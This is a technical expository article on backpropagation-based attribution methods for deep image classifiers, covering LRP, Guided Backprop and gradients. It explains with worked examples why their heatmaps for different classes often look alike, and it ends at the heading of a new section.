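# Class discrimination and faithfulness in backpropagation-based attribution for deep networks

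## How a score is traced backward, and what is asked of the result

Backpropagation-based attribution methods are ways to find which parts of an input produced a neural network's output. They take one output score, such as the score for "dog" in an image classifier, and send it backward through the network layer by layer until every pixel has a number. The resulting grid of numbers is an attribution map, which people usually view as a heatmap laid over the image. They use it mainly to check whether a classifier gave the right label for a bad reason, which they can't tell from the label alone.

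Users want an attribution map to change with the class, so that a photograph of a dog beside a cat yields visibly different maps for "dog" and "cat". They also want it to show what the network used to compute the score, which may differ from what a person would have looked at. Many methods achieve one of these goals by sacrificing the other, mostly because of the arithmetic of the backward pass, which is simple enough to do by hand on a small network.

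### From pixels to logits

The networks in this literature are mostly convolutional image classifiers: stacks of layers, each made of many simple units called neurons. A neuron $j$ takes the activations $x_i$ of neurons in the layer below, multiplies each by a learned weight $w_{ij}$, adds a bias $b_j$, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function $g$:

$$z_{ij}=x_i w_{ij},\qquad z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}+b_j,\qquad x_j=g(z_j).$$

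The term $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and nearly every rule below is a way of handling these contributions. In a convolutional layer, each neuron connects only to a small patch of the layer below, and the layer applies the same weights at every position. The usual choice of $g$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $g(z)=\max(0,z)$, which outputs zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Activations after a ReLU are therefore never negative, and for any image some neurons are active and the rest output zero.

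The last layer outputs one number per class, the logit $y_t$. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, $p_t=e^{y_t}/\sum_s e^{y_s}$. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding five to every logit leaves them unchanged. The target class is the class whose score a method explains, whether or not the network predicted it. Propagation usually starts from the target's logit rather than its probability.

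The backward pass itself comes from training, where the chain rule gives the derivative of an output with respect to every activation below it:

$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_i}=\sum_j w_{ij}\,g'(z_j)\,\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_j}.$$

For a ReLU, $g'(z_j)$ is 1 if the neuron was active and 0 if it was off. Attribution methods keep this backward pass from the output to the input but change the computation at some step.

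### Gradients and their close relatives

The simplest map is the gradient itself, $R_i=\partial y_t/\partial x_i$, often with the sign dropped, in which case it goes by the name of saliency map. It measures sensitivity, meaning how much the logit would move if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. Sensitivity is a different thing from contribution, and Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with money. Suppose a person's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which is good advice about where to put the next dollar. Yet of the final 115,000 dollars, the first investment supplied 105,000 and the second only 10,000. Multiplying the gradient by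 the input recovers these amounts:

$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient times input still takes its gradient at a single point, and that can go wrong. Take the function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input assigns nothing to the only input there is, although $f$ would be 0 without it. Integrated Gradients gets around this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$, usually an input of all zeros, to the actual input:

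$$R_i=(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_i}\Big(\bar{x}+u(x-\bar{x})\Big)\,du.$$

In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half. Multiplying it by 2 gives 1, the whole value of $f$. In general, the attributions sum to the target's score at the input minus its score at the baseline, a property called completeness.

DeconvNet and Guided Backprop go a different way and alter only the ReLU step. The true gradient stops at every neuron that was off during the forward pass. DeconvNet disregards the forward pass at that point and stops any backward signal that is itself negative, and Guided Backprop applies both filters. For a signal of size 3 arriving from above, the three rules as Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, describe them work out like this:

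| Neuron in the forward pass | Signal from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| active | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| off | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| off | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided Backprop produces much cleaner pictures than the gradient, but they may not be more faithful. Deng and colleagues point out that DeconvNet's backward ReLU was meant to keep intermediate values non-negative, which is not directly related to explaining a prediction.

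### Dividing relevance among inputs

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, started from bookkeeping instead of derivatives. Their method, LRP for short, gives the target's output neuron a relevance equal to its score and every other output neuron a relevance of zero. Each neuron then divides its relevance among its inputs according to what they contributed to it, and each input adds up what arrives from all the neurons above. The procedure runs afresh for each target class. The most direct way of dividing is in plain proportion, $R_i=\sum_j (z_{ij}/z_j)R_j$. When large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, $z_j$ is close to zero and the fractions explode, so the epsilon rule adds a small constant that pushes the denominator away from zero:

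$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

The $\varepsilon$ term absorbs a little relevance, and the bias absorbs some too. If a neuron's inputs contribute 8 and its bias contributes 2, the inputs receive only 80% of the neuron's relevance unless the implementation redistributes the bias's share to them.

The alpha-beta rule, from the same paper, treats positive and negative contributions separately. With $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ for the positive and negative parts of a contribution, it reads

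$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}-\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1.$$

Bach and colleagues wrote the alpha-beta rule with a plus sign and the condition $\alpha+\beta=1$. Later papers, among them *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), flip the sign of beta, so the condition becomes $\alpha-\beta=1$ and readers need to check which version a paper uses. In the later version, the rule distributes alpha times the neuron's relevance over the positive contributions and subtracts beta times that relevance over the negative ones, so the condition keeps the total unchanged. This assumes that the neuron has contributions of both signs. If it has no negative ones, the second fraction is zero over zero and an implementation needs a special case. The 2016 paper recommends a common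 setting, $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, for sharp heatmaps.

Setting alpha to 1 and beta to 0 removes the negative side altogether and leaves the z+ rule:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\,R_j.$$

Two groups derived this formula in other ways. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) looked for a reference point at which neuron $j$ outputs zero and credited each input for its distance from that point. When activations cannot be negative and the bias is not positive, shrinking the positively weighted inputs toward zero always reaches such a point, so those inputs get all the credit. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) described a random walk down the network in which each step goes from a neuron to one of its inputs with probability proportional to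 $x_i w_{ij}^+$. A neuron's relevance is the probability that the walk passes through it.

The effect of the choice of rule is easiest to see on one neuron. Suppose three inputs contribute +6, +2 and −6, the sum is 2, and the neuron has relevance 2 to distribute. The epsilon rule, with a negligible epsilon, assigns the inputs 6, 2 and −6. The alpha-beta rule with alpha 2 and beta 1 assigns 3, 1 and −2, and the z+ rule assigns 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Each set adds up to 2 and gives the first input three times as much relevance as the second, but the third input's relevance ranges from −6 to 0.

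The z+ rule needs non-negative inputs, and pixels often fail that condition, because preprocessing shifts them so that black is a negative number. For the first layer Montavon and colleagues therefore derived a separate rule, written $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ or z-beta, from the lowest and highest values $l_i$ and $h_i$ that a pixel can take:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\,R_j,\qquad q_{ij}=(x_i-l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ +(h_i-x_i)\,|w_{ij}^-|.$$

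In this formula, the numerator for a positive weight is the weight times the pixel's distance above its minimum. For a negative weight, it is the weight's magnitude times the pixel's distance below its maximum. Each pixel is measured from the value that would contribute least to the neuron's activation, so no numerator can be negative. Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019), in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, call this formula the common choice for the final step to the image in methods derived from LRP.

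Part of the difference between the gradient methods and LRP is notation. Ancona and colleagues proved that the epsilon rule gives the same result as multiplying the input by a modified gradient, in which the ratio $g(z)/z$ replaces the slope $g'(z)$ at every nonlinearity. For a ReLU the ratio and the slope are equal, 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is off, so in a pure ReLU network epsilon-LRP is gradient times input (as long as epsilon is negligible). The "Rescale" version of DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a reference input, can be written the same way. It replaces the slope with $(g(z)-g(\bar{z}))/(z-\bar{z})$, where $\bar{z}$ is the neuron's sum under the reference input, and multiplies by the input's difference from the reference instead of the input itself. With a reference of all zeros, no biases and a nonlinearity that maps zero to zero, it gives the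 same result as epsilon-LRP. The proofs do not extend to the z+ rule or to alpha-beta in general, because these rules treat positive and negative contributions differently and the chain rule does not.

### A network with three hidden neurons

Consider a network whose last hidden layer has three neurons, with activations $h_1=10$, $h_2=2$ and $h_3=2$ on some image. There are three classes and no biases:

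$$y_{\text{dog}}=h_1+h_2=12,\qquad y_{\text{cat}}=0.9\,h_1+h_3=11,\qquad y_{\text{car}}=0.2\,h_1=2.$$

One might think of $h_1$ as a detector for fur or for animals in general, $h_2$ as something specific to dogs and $h_3$ as something specific to cats, though the arithmetic does not depend on that reading. The softmax gives dog 73%, cat 27% and car almost nothing. The z+ rule divides each logit as follows:

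| Target class | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (12) | 10 (83%) | 2 (17%) | 0 |
| Cat (11) | 9 (82%) | 0 | 2 (18%) |
| Car (2) | 2 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

The shared neuron $h_1$ receives all of the relevance for car, roughly five sixths for dog, and nearly the same share for cat. The pixels beneath $h_1$ receive these same shares, so the dog and cat heatmaps will look almost alike. All the weights are positive or zero, so gradient times input and the epsilon rule produce the same table as the z+ rule. The similarity is therefore not due to the z+ rule alone.

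### Three properties

Each row of the table adds up to the logit it explains. That is conservation, the requirement that total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next all the way down to the pixels:

$$y_t=\dots=\sum_j R_j=\sum_i R_i=\dots=\sum_{\text{pixels}}R_p.$$

Conservation puts relevance in the same unit as the logit, so a relevance of 2 means two points of logit, but it does very little to make the values correct. Montavon and colleagues give two maps that satisfy conservation perfectly. One spreads the score evenly over all pixels, and the other assigns the entire score to the first pixel. The plain gradient does not satisfy conservation but can still be informative about sensitivity.

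Class discrimination means that maps for different target classes on the same image differ as the evidence for those classes differs. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) gives a standard example of a method without this property. On a picture of a zebra and an elephant, LRP produced the same map for both classes, highlighting both animals each time. The differences between maps must reflect differences in the evidence, because random noise drawn anew for each class would also yield different maps, and two classes that truly rest on the same features should have similar ones.

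Faithfulness is how well a map matches what the network used to compute the output being explained. It is hard to judge because there is no known correct map to compare with. If the map for "boat" highlights the water, the map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network identifies boats by the water around them. Ancona and colleagues warn that people who judge by eye will favour maps that match their own expectations, and may mark down a method that accurately shows a network relying on unexpected features.

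We can check the maps directly, at least in the small network. Setting $h_1$ to zero lowers the dog logit from 12 to 2, while setting $h_2$ to zero lowers it only to 10. The z+ map for dog matches these drops exactly, assigning 10 points to $h_1$ and 2 to $h_2$. The map for cat is also exactly right. Two maps that barely differ can therefore both be faithful, so a correct account of the logit does not guarantee class discrimination.

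### Two questions

Asking what produced a logit is different from asking what favoured one class over another. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) phrases these questions as "Why P?" and "Why P, rather than Q?", and they can have quite different answers for the same image. In this example, the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by 1 point. Of that margin, $h_1$ contributes $10-9=1$, $h_2$ contributes 2, and $h_3$ contributes $-2$. So $h_1$, which has 83% of the relevance for dog, contributes less to the margin than $h_2$, which has 17%. The neuron $h_3$ is absent from the dog map, but it reduces the margin by as much as $h_2$ increases it.

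Switching the neurons off one at a time makes the difference concrete:

| Neuron set to zero | Dog logit | Cat logit | Dog probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 11 | 73% |
| $h_1$ | 2 | 2 | 47% |
| $h_2$ | 10 | 11 | 27% |
| $h_3$ | 12 | 9 | 95% |

Losing $h_1$ ruins the dog logit but leaves dog and cat tied. Losing $h_2$ barely dents the logit and changes the prediction to cat.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, extend this point with an argument about linear classifiers. If the weight of one feature increases by the same amount for every class, all the logits rise equally. The probabilities and the prediction stay the same, but the feature's attribution goes up for every class. In the small network, adding 1 to the weight of $h_1$ in all three logits changes them to 22, 21 and 12. The network still gives the same probabilities for every image, but the share of $h_1$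 in the dog map grows from 83% to 91%. The margin between dog and cat still splits into 1, 2 and −2. Wang and Wang conclude that single-class attribution is an improper way to explain a classification. That seems too strong if the question is about the logit, since the logit did change and the map correctly reflected that. But the criticism is hard to answer when such a map is used to explain the decision.

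The distinction also appears in full-sized networks. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated one of Wang and Wang's experiments on nine pretrained ImageNet classifiers. The experiment shifted every pixel by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the sign of a map, and measured the effect on the target class. Using maps made from the gradient of the target's logit alone raised that logit. Using maps that subtracted the gradient of the strongest competing class, or a probability-weighted mix of the gradients of all competing classes, from the target's gradient raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy. Because the test concerns gradients, it is evidence about sensitivity more than about contribution, but it does show that a map that is good for changing either the logit or the probability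 need not be good for changing the other.

Software tends to make it unclear which output a map explains. Wang and Wang note that Integrated Gradients was proposed to explain the probability. PyTorch classifiers usually leave out the final softmax, so people often apply the method to the logit without mentioning the change.

### Two kinds of test

The pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced for crowded scenes, takes the highest point of a map and counts a hit if that point falls on an object of the target class. The score is the share of hits, averaged over classes, regardless of whether the classifier's prediction was right.

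A perturbation test removes or inserts pixels in order of relevance and records how the output changes. If the target's output falls quickly when the test removes the top-ranked pixels first, the map's ranking is good.

The choice of recorded output can decide the result of a perturbation test. In the small network, a test on the hidden neurons supports the z+ ranking, with $h_1$ first, if it records the dog logit, but supports removing $h_2$ first if it records the dog probability.

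## Why maps for different classes look alike

In the three-neuron network, the maps for dog and cat looked alike because both logits depended mostly on the same neuron. In full-sized networks, the resemblance is much closer. Gu, Yang and Tresp, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, ran LRP on AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet. They used the z-beta rule in the first layer and the z+ rule in every layer above it, and made four maps for each image. Three of the maps each explained one of the network's top three predictions. The fourth explained ten classes together, drawn at random from the hundred highest-scoring ones. The four maps were almost identical on every network.

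The top three predictions for a photograph are often closely related, such as three breeds of dog, so their maps ought to be similar. The ten random classes are better evidence of weak class discrimination, although adding ten classes together also blurs what is specific to each.

### Masks and switches

Gu and colleagues attributed the similarity to two records from the forward pass. One is the ReLU mask, which marks the active neurons. The other is the set of pooling switches. Max-pooling layers shrink the grid of activations by keeping only the largest value in each small window, and the switches record which neuron produced it. In the backward pass, a neuron that output zero receives no relevance because it contributed nothing, and all the relevance in a pooling window goes to the neuron with the largest value. Neither record depends on the target class, so the backward pass follows the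 same routes to the same pixels whichever logit it starts from. Gu and colleagues argued that this pattern of pixels is what people see in the heatmap, and they thought the same argument explained the behaviour of DeconvNet, Guided Backprop and the plain gradient.

The argument shows only which pixels can receive relevance, not how much each one gets. If two neurons are active, one class could divide its relevance between them 9 to 1 and another 1 to 9, which would produce opposite maps even though both classes reach both neurons. Gu and colleagues concede that the values may differ slightly between classes, and their remedy, which subtracts one map from another, depends on those differences. But the masks don't explain why the differences are only slight.

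The gradient is the clearest evidence that something other than the masks and switches makes the values alike across classes. It uses the same masks and switches, yet Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that gradient maps from a trained VGG16 change greatly from one class to another.

### Active neurons take most of the relevance

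Part of the answer is visible in the z+ rule once the activation $x_i$ moves outside the sum:

$$R_i = x_i\sum_j w_{ij}^+\,\frac{R_j}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}w_{i'j}^+}.$$

The target class affects this formula only through the relevances $R_j$ from the layer above. The factor $x_i$ is the same for every class. If two neurons have equal weights, one with activation 10 gets five times as much relevance as one with activation 2, whether the target is "dog" or "fire engine".

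Zhang and colleagues deliberately designed Excitation Backprop to favour active neurons. They started from Selective Tuning, a model of visual attention in which the neurons of each layer compete and the winner takes everything, which produces a binary map. They replaced this competition with the random walk that gives the z+ rule. If two inputs contribute 8 and 2 to a neuron, winner-take-all passes everything to the first, while the random walk moves to the first with probability 80% and to the second with probability 20%.

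The design assumes that activations are never negative and that a neuron's activation rises with its confidence that it has detected its feature. If both hold, the weights in the walk can be read as how much a feature counts for the neuron above, and the activations as how strongly the feature is present in the image. But a feature that is strongly present is strongly present whatever the target class. Zhang and colleagues' own GoogLeNet map for "elephant" failed to suppress a zebra in the same photograph, and they added a contrastive version to deal with this.

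Activations alone can't explain the similarity either. In a ReLU network, gradient times input follows the rule $R_i=x_i\sum_j w_{ij}R_j/z_j$, which has the same factor $x_i$ at every layer, but its maps depend much more on the class because its weights keep their signs.

### Averaging at every layer

To see what happens without negative signs, extend the three-neuron network downward by one layer. Suppose that $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ each draw on three lower neurons, and that the z+ rule divides their relevance like this:

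| Relevance from | to $a_1$ | to $a_2$ | to $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| $h_2$ | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| $h_3$ | 50% | 10% | 40% |

At this layer, the dog class has 83% of its relevance on $h_1$ and 17% on $h_2$, while the cat class has 82% on $h_1$ and 18% on $h_3$. One layer lower, dog has 58%, 23% and 18% on the three neurons, and cat has 58%, 18% and 24%. The largest gap between the classes falls from 18 percentage points to 5. Each class's map in the lower layer is a weighted average of the same three rows, and because the rows overlap, the averages differ less than the weights did. As long as the shares are non-negative and add up to one, the total difference between two classes can never increase as relevance is passed to lower layers.

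Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, turned this into a theorem. One step of the z+ rule is multiplication by a matrix whose entries are the shares, all of them zero or positive. A full backward pass multiplies the starting relevance by a chain of such matrices, $A_1A_2A_3\cdots$, with $A_1$ nearest the pixels. Under certain conditions the chain converges to a matrix of rank one:

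$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}A_i = c\,\gamma^{\mathsf T}.$$

Multiplying any vector $v$ by this matrix gives $c\,(\gamma^{\mathsf T}v)$, which always lies along $c$. The starting vector, which depends on the target class, therefore affects only the size of the result and possibly its sign. People rescale maps before displaying them, which removes the differences in size.

A two-by-two matrix shows the effect. Take

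$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and start from $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. One multiplication gives $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, with a cosine of 0.8. A second gives $(5,4)$ and $(4,5)$, with a cosine of 0.976, and a third gives $(14,13)$ and $(13,14)$, with a cosine of 0.997. A rotation would keep the two vectors at right angles forever.

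The theorem requires the matrices to be non-negative and bounded in size, with no zero columns. The sequence must also converge to a limit that has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. The identity matrix shows why the last condition is needed. It is non-negative, but its columns are orthogonal, and it leaves $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ unchanged instead of mixing them. Similarly, if two classes used entirely separate sets of neurons in every layer, their maps would stay separate.

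The core of the proof is short. Let $s_n$ be the smallest cosine between any two columns of the product of the first $n$ matrices, and rescale those columns to unit vectors $v_i$. Multiplying by one more non-negative matrix makes every new column a combination of the old ones, with weights that are zero or positive. For two new columns with weights $a_i$ and $b_j$,

$$\cos=\frac{\sum_{ij}a_ib_j\,v_i\cdot v_j}{\lVert\sum_i a_iv_i\rVert\,\lVert\sum_j b_jv_j\rVert}\;\ge\;\frac{\sum_{ij}a_ib_j\,s_n}{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)\left(\sum_j b_j\right)}=s_n.$$

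The bound on the numerator follows from the fact that no two old columns have a cosine below $s_n$, and the bound on the denominator follows from the triangle inequality. So the widest angle between columns never increases. The rest of the proof shows that this angle shrinks to zero unless the limit has one of the excluded forms.

### How fast it happens in real networks

Because the theorem concerns infinitely many layers and VGG16 has only sixteen, Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the shapes of VGG16's layers, treating each convolution as if it covered a single position. Chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, even when half their entries were zero. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product pointed in the same direction to within the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

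Each neuron in a convolutional layer connects to a small patch of the layer's input, and the patch size affects how relevance mixes. A convolution with a one-by-one window doesn't mix positions, so convergence happens separately at each position. Overlapping windows spread relevance between neighbouring positions, and fully connected layers, such as those at the top of VGG16, mix all positions at once. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, but its last convolutional layers work on a seven-by-seven grid, where a few three-by-three convolutions connect most positions.

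Sixt and colleagues tested actual networks on 200 images. They replaced the relevance at the last layer with random vectors, propagated pairs of these vectors down the network and measured the cosine between the results at each layer. Under plain-proportion LRP and DeepLIFT, the vectors did not converge. Under almost all the other modified rules, the cosine rose to at least 0.99, and on a six-layer network trained on small images, the median under the z+ rule exceeded 0.999999. This is stronger evidence than comparing the top three predictions, because random vectors share no evidence about the picture, so if they produce the same map, the resemblance comes from the propagation rule.

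The cosine evidence is slightly weaker for convolutional layers because Sixt and colleagues measured the cosine separately at each position. Even with values near 1, the map for one class could highlight the left half of the image and the map for another the right half. They also compared whole maps, which avoids this problem. They made maps for the true class and a random class and compared them using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example on VGG16, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" differed only by thousandths on a scale from 0 to 1.

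Negative entries help, but they don't always prevent convergence. If the off-diagonal entries of the example matrix become −1, the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ turn into $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$, then $(5,-4)$ and $(-4,5)$. The cosines are −0.8 and −0.976, so the vectors approach the same line but point in opposite directions, and the maps become alike except for a flipped sign. The alpha-beta rule produces negative entries at the common setting of alpha 2 and beta 1, but Sixt and colleagues found that it still converged. With alpha 5 and beta 4, convergence on VGG16 was weaker, but the maps were noisier.

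PatternNet, which replaces the weights with estimates of the signal in each neuron's input, converges for a related reason. Its formula biases every estimated vector toward the direction in which the layer's inputs vary most. In almost all of VGG16's layers, the strongest direction of the matrix of these vectors was more than six times as strong as the next.

The best test of the explanation was a modified version of DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each contribute to the other when it passes through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed that exchange, the method converged, as their theory predicted. They also rejected outright the explanation based on masks and switches. They seem right about the values, but the masks still determine which pixels can have a nonzero value.

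They say so few people had noticed that maps for different classes look alike partly because of the data. Pictures in the standard collections (MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet) mostly contain one kind of object, so a map that ignores the class will usually still highlight the right object.

### Guided Backprop and the recovered image

The theorem doesn't cover Guided Backprop, because its backward ReLU sets negative signals to zero, so the backward pass is not a chain of fixed matrices. Nie and colleagues analysed Guided Backprop in a network with one convolutional layer, one fully connected layer, and weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. They proved that, with enough filters, the map for any class is approximately the input image.

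The reason is an averaging argument. Consider one image patch $y$, a set of $N$ filters $w_i$, and the weights $v_i$ that connect each filter's response at that patch to the target logit. Guided Backprop returns to the patch

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,v_i)\;w_i\,\mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot y>0].$$

The last factor is 1 for filters that responded to the patch and 0 for the rest. With many filters, the sum approaches $N$ times the average of $\max(0,v_i)$ times the average of the remaining part. The first average is a positive constant, the same for every class, because random weights to "dog" and to "cat" have the same distribution. The second average lies along $y$ because the filters are spread evenly over all directions, the last factor keeps the half that have a positive dot product with the patch, and their components perpendicular to $y$ cancel. The result for each patch is therefore approximately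 a scaled copy of that patch, and the copies add up to the picture. For the plain gradient, $v_i$ replaces $\max(0,v_i)$. Its average is zero, so the copies cancel and leave only noise, which is appropriate for an untrained network.

This recovery depends on small filters. Nie and colleagues estimated that on the order of a thousand filters, each covering three by three pixels in three colours, would recover a patch to within an error of 0.1. A fully connected layer treats the whole image as one patch and needs vastly more. In their experiments, 70,000 fully connected neurons recovered an image less clearly than 64 convolutional filters did, even though the fully connected network received an image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. DeconvNet, which ignores the forward mask, produced noise in the simple network. It began to recover the image once they added max-pooling, because a pooling switch usually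 selects an active neuron, which restores most of the forward mask.

The argument is less rigorous for trained networks. Trained filters respond to particular features, such as edges, so the map omits patches without edges and recovers the image only partially. To explain why the map still doesn't depend on the class, Nie and colleagues showed that two neurons in VGG16's first fully connected layer have nearly the same histogram of weights, and inferred that signals from either would produce nearly the same map. But a histogram doesn't show which weight goes with which input, so two neurons could have identical histograms and very different maps.

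Their measurements are more convincing than this step. Across 10,000 images, gradient maps for two random classes differed much more than Guided Backprop or DeconvNet maps did, in both a trained and an untrained VGG16. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the other two hardly changed.

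Nie and colleagues concluded that these maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decision, but they gave too little weight to the recovery being only partial. Which patches survive depends on the trained convolutional layers, so the map carries some information about the network, though very little about why one class beat another. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) takes a similar view of modified backpropagation in general, treating the maps as pictures of the input information that the network used and not as scores for the inputs. It also objects that earlier theories only describe known behaviour and predict nothing new, which is a little unfair to Sixt and colleagues, who predicted what would happen to the altered DeepLIFT. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still lists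 modified backpropagation rules as a cause of failed sanity checks, with Guided Backprop as the example.

### Putting the signs back

If the loss of negative signals is the common cause, restoring them should make the maps differ again. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) tests this with several methods on VGG16. For each image in PASCAL VOC07, it compares the map for the highest-scoring class with the map for the lowest-scoring class by computing a rank correlation between their edge patterns. A correlation of 1 means that the maps have the same structure.

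| Method | Positive signals only | Signs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop, against the plain gradient | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| RectGrad, against a version that also passes large negative signals | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| LRP with the z+ rule, against plain proportion | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Grad-CAM with absolute values, against ordinary Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.03 |

RectGrad is a variant of Guided Backprop that passes a signal only where activation times gradient exceeds a threshold. Unlike the other methods in the table, Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over each channel (the grid of responses from one filter) and adds up the channels, weighted by these averages. When Khakzar and colleagues changed only the addition, taking absolute values first, the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.69. At earlier layers, the altered version's correlation was between 0.94 and 0.99. A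 single step that discards signs can therefore remove much of a method's class information, even without a long chain of matrices.

The comparison isolates the cause well, since each pair differs mainly in its treatment of signs. Comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring classes is also a demanding test, because they should have little in common. The right-hand column is harder to interpret because gradient maps are noisy, and noise lowers the correlation just as real class discrimination does. Khakzar and colleagues report that on many images, the maps with signs still seemed to them to highlight the same things for different classes, and they note that other groups had reported the opposite. Even so, a correlation of 0.99 is far too high for two classes at opposite ends of the network's ranking, and a restricted version of the pointing game gave consistent results.

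### The dispute over Deep Taylor decomposition

These results were awkward for LRP because its z+ rule had a theoretical justification, the derivation by Montavon and colleagues from Deep Taylor decomposition. The reference point in that derivation is called a root point. Expanding a function around a root point $\tilde{x}$ splits its output into one term per input:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})\,(x_i-\tilde{x}_i).$$

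A good root point for a whole network is hard to find, so the method chooses one for each neuron and works down layer by layer. Later authors cited this derivation as a reason to trust LRP. If the rule it supports gives nearly the same map for every class, the derivation must guarantee less than they supposed.

Gu and colleagues had already objected to what they took to be an assumption of deep Taylor decomposition, that every neuron's relevance equals its activation. They argued that this holds only at the last layer. They also showed that the first-order approximation did not cause the problem, since the higher-order terms lead to the same rules under the same assumption. But the version for deep networks needs only a weaker assumption, that relevance equals activation times a constant positive factor. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point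 out that this factor cannot be constant for all inputs. It could be constant near a particular input, but only if the root point lies in the same linear region, the zone around the input in which the network's gradient does not change.

The linear region also matters for the expansion itself. Consider $f(x)=\max(0,x-1)$ at $x=3$, where the output is 2. Expanding from the edge of the active region, $\tilde{x}=1$ with slope 1, correctly gives $1\times(3-1)=2$. At $\tilde{x}=0$, the output and slope are both zero, so the expansion gives 0. Sixt and Landgraf proved that working layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which root points are valid.

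They then showed that if the root points within that region stay fixed when the input moves slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root, which is very close to the noisy map that Montavon and colleagues wanted to improve on. If the root points move with the input, as they do under the z+ rule, the rate at which they move enters the formula for relevance at the next layer down. The theory does not restrict that rate, so a suitable choice of root points can justify any map.

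Practical implementations do not compute the root points. When Sixt and Landgraf computed them for a small untrained network with random weights, three layers and ten inputs, every rule they tried placed some of them outside the valid region. With the gamma rule, which favours positive weights without discarding negative ones, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input. This result is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in VGG16, but it is enough to refute a guarantee, which was their only aim. They expect deeper networks to do worse because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

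The LRP side replied with experiments. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) introduced a benchmark in which a network answers questions about images and its maps are checked against annotations. Sixt and Landgraf, who cite the work as Arras and colleagues, report its claim that Deep Taylor's maps do not suffer from the insensitivity found earlier. They made z+ maps on the same benchmark for the correct answer, an incorrect answer and a different question, and then stressed how hard it is to judge explanations by experiment. A map can score well against the benchmark's annotations by following the question, even if it is the same for every answer. For the question "what colour is the large cube?", the cube is the right place to highlight whether the target answer is "red" or "blue".

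## Negative relevance: evidence against a class, or mere unimportance

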